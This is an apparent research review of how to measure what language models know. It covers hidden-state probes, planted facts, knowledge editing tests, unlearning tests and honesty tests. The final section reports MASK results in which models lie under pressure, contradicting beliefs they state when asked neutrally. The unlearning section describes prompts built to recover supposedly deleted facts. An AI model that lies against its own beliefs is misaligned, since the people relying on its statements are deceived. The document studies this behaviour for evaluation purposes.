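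The classifier gave the highest $K$ for all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best score from the model's output probabilities, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative gaps, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The researchers call the difference hidden knowledge.

The main example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives Gemma's scores.

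| Answer | Right? | Answer probability | Verification | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

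Answer probability does badly here partly because the two right answers split the probability between them. If "Volvo" were the only right answer, it would score higher than the wrong answer in three out of four pairs. Verification and the classifier avoid this problem because they score each answer separately. Verification was the best output score in every setting, so split probability doesn't explain the 40% gap.

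A perfect $K$ can also be less impressive than it sounds. The classifier's scores estimate the probability that an answer is right, and both right answers score below 0.5, so the classifier would reject both if it were used to judge single answers.

A more serious flaw is that the example's question contains the word "Volvo". The researchers removed questions that contained the reference answer, but this one stayed in because its reference answer was "Volvo Buses". A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly.

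Some of the other results don't depend on this example. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. Choosing the sample the classifier ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. If the classifier does detect what the model knows, the model can know a fact and still score zero on it in 1,000 samples.

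But those samples all came from the original question. The definition of $K$ covers every phrasing, but the experiment used only one to save computing time. The knowledge was therefore hidden under that wording, but may not be under others. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt would draw out some knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states. Trying several names and templates first would show how much remains hidden.

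### What the classifier might have learned

A classifier's success may partly reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model knows. *Inside-Out* trained its classifier on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test questions. The classifier therefore can't have learned from them who makes the Volvo B58, but it could have learned what right answers generally look like. The right answers in its training data were those that the model gave without random sampling and that matched the database exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The classifier could separate the two groups partly by style, and it would then favor the reference answers, which come from the same database.

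Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that an answer's style can be enough to predict whether it is right. They had small models write conclusions to logical arguments, then predicted which conclusions were right. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, gave an AUC of 0.947, while a classifier using the model's hidden states got only 0.818. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, though, which are easier to spot than a wrong name.

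In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A classifier separated the valid from the invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but much of this hidden knowledge was already visible in the model's own scores for "yes" and "no". The gap between those scores separated the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. "Yes" always scored higher, but the gap was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores.

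This is a good reason to distrust a simple count of yes and no answers. But it doesn't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and a bias that raises every answer's verification score equally doesn't change their order. The logic task may also be a poor guide to how models recall facts.

A classifier that detects information private to one model should do worse when given another model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classifiers predicted from the question alone whether a particular model would answer it correctly. On factual questions, for two of the three models, they did about as well with another model's hidden states as with the model's own. Much of what they detected was therefore probably the difficulty of the question.

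But two models were usually right or wrong together, on about 80% of factual questions, so a good predictor of one model's correctness also works well for the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness better than the other model's did, by about 5%, for every model and factual dataset. They had no such advantage in mathematics. This supports the idea that hidden states contain some information about what a particular model can recall, but the effect is modest. The same control would be useful for *Inside-Out*. If Llama's hidden states ranked the candidate answers as well as Gemma's did, the ranking would be weak evidence of what Gemma knows.

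### Giving the model the first token

Giving a model the start of an answer can also provide evidence, without a classifier, that it stores facts it fails to recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

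A low probability for "Charles" keeps the probability of the full answer "Charles Darwin" low, even if the model gives "Darwin" a high probability after "Charles".

A first token also makes guessing easier. "Charles" rules out most naturalists, and a long token can give away most of a name. Sok and colleagues found that random first tokens lowered accuracy, but this shows only that the content of the hint matters. A better control compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and was equally probable beforehand. The models continued more confidently from the right one, which is hard to explain if they knew nothing about the answer.

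The models also solved most of the corrected questions by reasoning before they answered, without any hint. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. But a model can also work out an answer from other facts, so a correct answer after reasoning doesn't prove that it had stored the fact. Even so, given the results with hints and reasoning, a low score is weak evidence that a fact is missing. For facts that are hard to guess, a high score is much stronger evidence that the model knows them.

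### Planting facts

None of these experiments has an independent record of what the model knows. Neither does Dong and colleagues' comparison of KaRR with human judgments, or ParaEval's comparison of models trained on the same documents. Researchers can get closer to such a record by planting facts themselves.

*Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023) compares three measures of knowledge by planting different amounts of information. One is the usual measure, the rank of the right answer among the model's predictions. The other two measure how much the predictions change when the prompt states the fact first, as in "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to". The predictions should hardly change if the model already knows the fact.

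The entropy measure looks at how spread out the probabilities are. Writing $P(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ before the model sees the fact, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

The measure is the entropy before the statement minus the entropy after it. It fails when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, and the statement swaps them. The entropy doesn't change, so the model seems to have known the fact all along. The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this by comparing the probabilities token by token, with $Q(v)$ for the probability after the statement:

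$$D = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

In the example, the divergence is 1.76, while for a model whose predictions stay the same it is zero.

For the test, Pezeshkpour took facts that BERT and another Google model, T5, had failed on and fine-tuned the models on increasingly incomplete sentences. One model might train on "John is married to Niki", "Mark married to Emma", "Liam to Ava", "William Sophia" and finally just "Noah", with the spouse as the word to predict. It should then know most about John's marriage and least about Noah's. The table shows how often each measure ranked two facts in the expected order.

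| Measure | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 51.6% | 30.9% |
| Entropy | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Divergence | 74.5% | 67.8% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so T5's 30.9% is odd. Many pairs may have tied in rank and counted as errors, in which case the ranking was too coarse for the task rather than misleading.

The experiment supports using the whole set of probabilities, but it provides little evidence about knowledge across phrasings. The models were tested on the complete sentences, so the fact they were supposed to know best was also the one they had seen in the test's exact wording. A measure could do well by detecting a memorized sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could reproduce biographies almost perfectly and still not answer questions about them. The comparison also left out the plain answer probability, so it doesn't show whether the more complicated measures are needed.

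In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. To avoid the problem of identical wording, they fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded statements of each fact. They then asked the models to name the answer and, separately, to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. The training data contained no questions of either kind.

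All the models learned to recognize right answers before they could produce them. At some points in training, a model could tell right answers from wrong ones much better than chance but could produce almost none of the right ones. Further training on unrelated facts had a similar effect, because the ability to produce answers collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. The same model can therefore count as knowing a fact on a recognition test but not on a test that requires it to produce the answer.

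Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They couldn't control what those models were trained on, so they relied on people writing much more about some of these subjects than others, and much more about recent years than earlier ones.

When the researchers trained the models to replace a planted answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A recognition test that checks only whether the model accepts the right answer would miss this. Ranking the new answer against distractors might reveal it, provided the old answer is one of them.

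Even in these experiments, the researchers know only what a model was trained on, not what it knows. But they can be certain that a model doesn't know an invented fact before it is trained on it. Applying KaRR, $K$ and the other scores to invented facts before training would therefore show how often each score wrongly indicates knowledge.

### What counts as knowing

The scores also disagree because researchers mean different things by knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions from philosophy to language models. It counts a model as believing a statement if the model is much more confident in that statement than in the alternatives. Ranking the answer against distractors tests this more directly than a raw answer probability or KaRR.

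| Definition | To know a true statement, a model must | What the scores test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Believe it and everything it implies, and believe nothing that contradicts it | Belief in the statement itself |
| Justified belief | Believe it and have a justification, such as a source or sound reasoning | Belief only |
| Virtue | Believe it only because of an aim at the truth | Belief, with some guesses excluded |
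| Prediction | Probably believe it and the relevant statements that follow from it | Belief in the statement itself |
| Knowledge store | Hold it in a distinct store of knowledge | Nothing directly |

Fierro and colleagues illustrate the differences with Llama 3 8B's answers about platypuses and mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals, and its other answers were that platypuses have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the first definition the model doesn't know the fact. It does by the second, because it could explain step by step why a platypus counts as a mammal. It also passes the prediction test, since almost no mammals lay eggs.

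The first definition is probably too strict. Plenty of people who know that platypuses lay eggs would still say that mammals don't, meaning mammals in general. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues argue similarly in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) that a high bar would exclude many things people sincerely believe. They prefer the term "beliefs" to "knowledge" because knowledge traditionally requires justification. They treat consistency as a matter of degree and measured it in models of about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

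The models gave the same answer 69.5% of the time when questions were reworded. In a second dataset, where both the subject's name and the wording of the relation changed, they gave the same answer 25.8% of the time. In one pair of prompts, the models had to say which award Mary Good had received and what Mary Lowe Good was the winner of. She won several awards, so two different answers could both be right, and 25.8% is probably too low.

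Hase and colleagues also tested implied facts. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain. When a model was right about the premise, it was right about the implied fact 85.6% of the time, but it could have learned the two facts separately. The reverse test is more revealing. A model that labels "vipers have brains" false should also label "vipers are vertebrates" false, and the models did so in only 16.5% of such cases. Detecting this kind of inconsistency requires testing other fact triples that follow from the first, not just more phrasings of a single triple.

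The five definitions don't mention wording because they treat a statement as the meaning of a sentence. Two templates with the same meaning express the same statement, so if a model accepts one and rejects the other, it isn't clear that the model believes the statement. Names are different because a person can know Shakespeare's occupation without having heard him called the Swan of Avon. A model's failure with an unusual alias is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge than failure with a plain rewording.

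The scores test justification less than any other requirement for knowledge, though many people consider it essential. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 47% supported the justified-belief definition and 62% supported the virtue definition, while 57% of the computer scientists supported each. The researchers suggest testing for justification by tracing an answer to training text that states the fact, or by checking the reasoning that leads to the answer. Removing facts from a test that a model could guess from a name helps a little, since it excludes one bad reason for a right answer.

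## Which rule suits tests of edited facts, deleted facts and honesty?

A score can credit a model with a fact it doesn't know (false credit) or fail to credit it with one it does know (false denial). The every-phrasing rule limits false credit, and the any-phrasing rule limits false denial. The right rule depends on which mistake does more harm given the purpose of the test.

### Edited facts

When a fact changes, a developer can edit a model's weights to make it give the new object instead of the old one. Users will ask about the fact in their own words, so the model should give the new object for every phrasing. False credit is the worse mistake, because the developer considers the fact corrected while some users still get the old answer. False denial usually leads only to an unnecessary second edit.

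In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built a test called CounterFact from the templates and facts in ParaRel. Its 21,919 edits all insert false facts, which a model is unlikely to give before the edit. One example, printed in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), changes Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London. The edit uses the prompt "Selma Kurz was employed in", and one prompt for testing it is "Selma Kurz took up work in".

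The paraphrase score is the share of reworded prompts after which the new object, $o^*$, is more probable than the old one, $o^c$. With $q_1, \dots, q_m$ for all the reworded prompts in the test:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[P(o^* \mid q_j) > P(o^c \mid q_j)\big]$$

The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. MEND and KE each train a second network to predict the weight changes. ROME, Meng and colleagues' own method, rewrites part of one layer. The "probability gap" is the average of $P(o^*) - P(o^c)$ under the reworded prompts, in percentage points. The last column covers other subjects that share the old object and should keep it.

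| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrase score | Probability gap | Other subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | −5.0 | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 28.9 | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 12.2 | 37.9% |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 99.9% | 95.8% | 59.2 | 6.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 62.7 | 75.4% |

Nearly every edit worked in the wording used to make it, so the first column barely separates the methods. The paraphrase score separates them better, but a model that answers "London" for everyone will also score well on paraphrases about Selma Kurz. KE scored almost as well as ROME, but it also gave the new object for most other subjects.

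The score is also an average, although this purpose requires the every-phrasing rule. Each record has two reworded prompts, so MEND's 65.4% means that between 31% and 65% of its edits passed on both. For ROME the range is 93% to 96%. An edit also passes if the new object is merely more probable than the old one. If the new object "London" has a probability of 0.02, the old object "Vienna" 0.01 and "Berlin" 0.50, the edit passes, although the model would usually answer Berlin. Even the unedited model passed about a quarter of the time.

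The paraphrase score for zsRE, an older set of questions, requires the new object to be the model's top answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports both versions under the same name, but zsRE and CounterFact scores aren't comparable. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) still used the two-object version in April 2026.

CounterFact's reworded prompts keep the subject's name. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a test that changes the name to an alias from Wikidata. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, it asks about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson. The model passes if any accepted name for the new object (here, the sibling) appears in the next 20 tokens it generates.

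Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, method and type of fact, far higher than on most of the test's other questions, which ask about facts that follow from the edit. But the test leaves out the hard cases, so this result is less reassuring than it looks beside Nishida and colleagues' results with pseudonyms and initials. The test counts only edits that worked under the main name, and only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, which excludes any alias the model never connected with the subject. The result shows that edits usually carry over to names the model already recognizes.

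This selection also makes it hard to compare methods, because a method that succeeds only on easy edits could get the best alias score. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 RippleEdits edits under several conditions, and between 18 and 99 passed the first check, depending on the condition. The alias scores for different conditions therefore cover different sets of facts, and the paper warns against comparing them directly.

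### What realistic tests of editing found

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found a larger problem in how earlier studies scored answers. Many used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if it first predicted something else. The scorer also cut the output to the length of the right answer and gave credit for partial matches.

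For a more realistic test, the researchers let the model write its answer and stop by itself, and had another language model grade it. The table averages results for six editing methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers built the QAEdit question set from ordinary trivia and search questions.

| Test | Edit prompt, old scoring | Edit prompt, realistic | Reworded, old scoring | Reworded, realistic |
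|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

More than half of the edits to zsRE and QAEdit facts failed even with the original question, and rewording it lowered the success rate by only about four more points. For CounterFact, rewording halved the success rate. Two of the newest methods, GRACE and WISE, did especially badly because the edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing, adding false information. When the researchers made 1,000 edits to one model in sequence, average success fell to about 10%, so an unnecessary second edit also has some downside.

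The results on CounterFact also suggest that its paraphrase score is lenient. ROME scored 96% to 99% in Meng and colleagues' tests, where the new object only had to be more probable than the old one. In the 2025 tests, a refined version of ROME matched the new object's tokens under reworded prompts only 42% to 47% of the time, even with teacher forcing. The models were different, but they were newer and mostly larger, so the change of measure probably explains much of the gap.

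*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited facts with true-or-false questions. After an edit to an actress's native language, for example, it asked whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. Every editing method did much worse on such questions than when the model had to produce the word "English". The study takes this as a sign that editing teaches a shortcut from the prompt to the target word. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that models trained on a replacement answer often still accept the old one. A good test of editing should therefore check that the model accepts the new answer and rejects the old one in every phrasing, including yes-or-no questions.

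### Deleted facts

Developers may also want to remove a fact from a model, for example because a private person has asked them to. Researchers call this unlearning. False denial is the worse mistake here, because anyone who finds the right wording may still be able to retrieve a fact that the test counts as gone. The any-phrasing rule suits this purpose, since one phrasing that brings out the fact is enough to show that deletion failed.

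In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the answers to 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The models were trained on the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which may inflate the probability of that exact sentence. The test therefore compares the probability of a paraphrase, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", with the probabilities of five altered versions, such as one ending in "Romance".

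The truth ratio divides the average score of the altered answers by the score of the paraphrased right one. With $\tilde{a}$ for the paraphrase, $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ for the altered answers and $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The exponents correct for length, so each score is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If the right answer has a score of 0.60 and the wrong ones have 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, their average is 0.20 and the ratio is 0.33, so the model favors the truth. If deletion brings the right answer down to 0.25 and the wrong ones average 0.25, the ratio is 1. (*Replay What Matters* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the wrong answers, which would change the first ratio to 0.31.)

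A very high ratio is a poor result because it can reveal the deleted fact. If the right answer scored 0.05 and the wrong ones 0.25, the ratio would be 5, and someone comparing the options could identify the right answer by its low score. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the ratios with those of a reference model that never trained on the deleted authors. They use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and treat a high p-value as successful forgetting. None of the four deletion methods they tried on two small models reached a p-value of even 0.05 when removing two authors. With more authors, the models that reached high p-values had become useless for other questions.

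But a high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference. With the 40 questions about two authors, the largest gap has to reach about 0.30 before the p-value falls below 0.05. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, it has to reach about 0.10. Even with 400 questions, a method could leave about 9% of the facts untouched and still pass, provided the remaining ratios matched the reference model's. That may be acceptable for comparing methods, but not for a person whose fact was left in the model.

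TOFU's truth ratio also rewords only the answer. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) varied the questions in *RWKU*. They tried to make models forget 200 famous people, then tested the models with 13,131 prompts. These include paraphrased questions, sentences with blanks and nine kinds of prompt meant to draw out facts the models were supposed to forget. One kind, "synonym manipulation", replaces a person's name with an alias or a place's name with an abbreviation. Others ask the question in reverse, in another language or as multiple choice.

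The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the model had to forget one at a time. The scores measure how much of the right answer's wording appears in the model's answer, so lower is better.

| Deletion method | Questions | Prompts meant to draw out the fact | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 1.9 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
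| Training against the facts (gradient ascent) | 31.6 | 46.7 | 39.1 |
| Negative preference optimization | 21.0 | 24.8 | 33.4 |
| Training to answer "I do not know" | 13.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 |

The last method looks effective when the test asks questions, but the model had mainly learned to decline them and could still fill in most of the blanks. Reversed questions, multiple choice and added text that pushed the model to answer were better than aliases at recovering facts, although multiple choice also makes guessing easier. Jin and colleagues kept only prompts that Llama 3 8B could answer before the deletion, so, as in RippleEdits, the aliases are mostly ones the model recognized.

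They also averaged the scores within each kind of prompt. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) instead apply the any-phrasing rule to each fact, counting it as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question, both alone and after three unrelated questions with their answers. With 15 paraphrases, the share of supposedly deleted facts that a model could still supply rose by up to 43% compared with asking one question. The share also rose on RWKU with nine paraphrases. Their own method, which trains the model to answer "No idea", reduced the share to zero on their set of little-known facts.

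The share also rose by 31% for the original model, from which nobody had deleted anything. Some of the increase therefore occurs because any model gets more answers right with more attempts, partly through lucky guesses. Comparing with a reference model that never saw the facts, as TOFU does, would show how many answers were lucky guesses. Counting these as knowledge is the smaller problem when testing deletion, but it could lead a developer to keep damaging a model to remove a fact that is already gone.

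*Learning What to Forget* (2026) adopts the strict rule and describes a low score as certifying that no paraphrase recovered the fact, but the score covers only the paraphrases tested. Other recent work is less strict. *SAUL* (2026) adds one rewording to each TOFU question. *Cascade* (2026) uses eleven prompts of five kinds for each question, including indirect questions and prompts with a partial clue, and averages the results across the kinds. If a model revealed deleted facts in half of the prompts with clues and in none of the others, the average would be 10%, even though at least half of the facts could be recovered.

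### Honesty

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, so a test of honesty first has to establish what the model believes. Because the belief doesn't have to be true, the test should measure how consistent the answers are, even though consistency is a misleading measure of knowledge when a model repeats the same mistake. Crediting a model with a belief it doesn't hold is the more serious mistake, because the test would then count an ordinary error as a lie.

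*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 situations in which a model has a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for an employer. Each situation concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers record what the model says under pressure. Separately, they ask it about the same proposition three times in a neutral way and, if the answer is yes or no, add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model converts each response into a value for the proposition.

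If the neutral answers disagree, MASK records "no belief", and nothing the model says under pressure counts as a lie. If they agree, a contradictory statement under pressure is a lie, while an evasive one isn't. (In one of the six types of situation, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so the belief questions are unnecessary.)

The check catches random answers fairly well. A model that chose yes or no with equal probability would give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, and five times in a row only 6% of the time. But a model that answered "yes" 80% of the time would pass all five about a third of the time, and one that always answered "yes" would always pass. For propositions about numbers, the check only repeats the same question three times, which tests randomness more than sensitivity to wording.

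The table gives some of the results. None of these models is current, but *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) still used the benchmark at the end of 2025. The "neither" column covers evasions, refusals and cases without a belief. The next column is the number of lies divided by the total number of lies and honest answers.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies among clear cases | Lie in any of ten runs |
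|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 63.0% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 35.8% |

MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. Llama 3.2 1B gets the best score in the table, 86.9%, even though it was explicitly honest less often than any other model. Its score is high because most of its responses fell into the "neither" column, which is a drawback of guarding against false credit.

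This also affects the study's best-known result, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the honesty score correlated at −0.60 with training compute. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative, and it disappeared for the stricter measure in the last column, which counts even a single lie in ten runs. At least part of the apparent decline in honesty came from small models having fewer stable beliefs to contradict.

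Two checks support MASK's labels. People who worked through 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But neither check fully separates lying from sensitivity to wording, because the prompts that apply pressure are longer than the neutral ones and often assign the model a role. Romanou and colleagues found that a persona alone can change a model's answers. Asking for the belief in prompts with the same role and length, but no reason to lie, would show how many of the contradictions come from the pressure.
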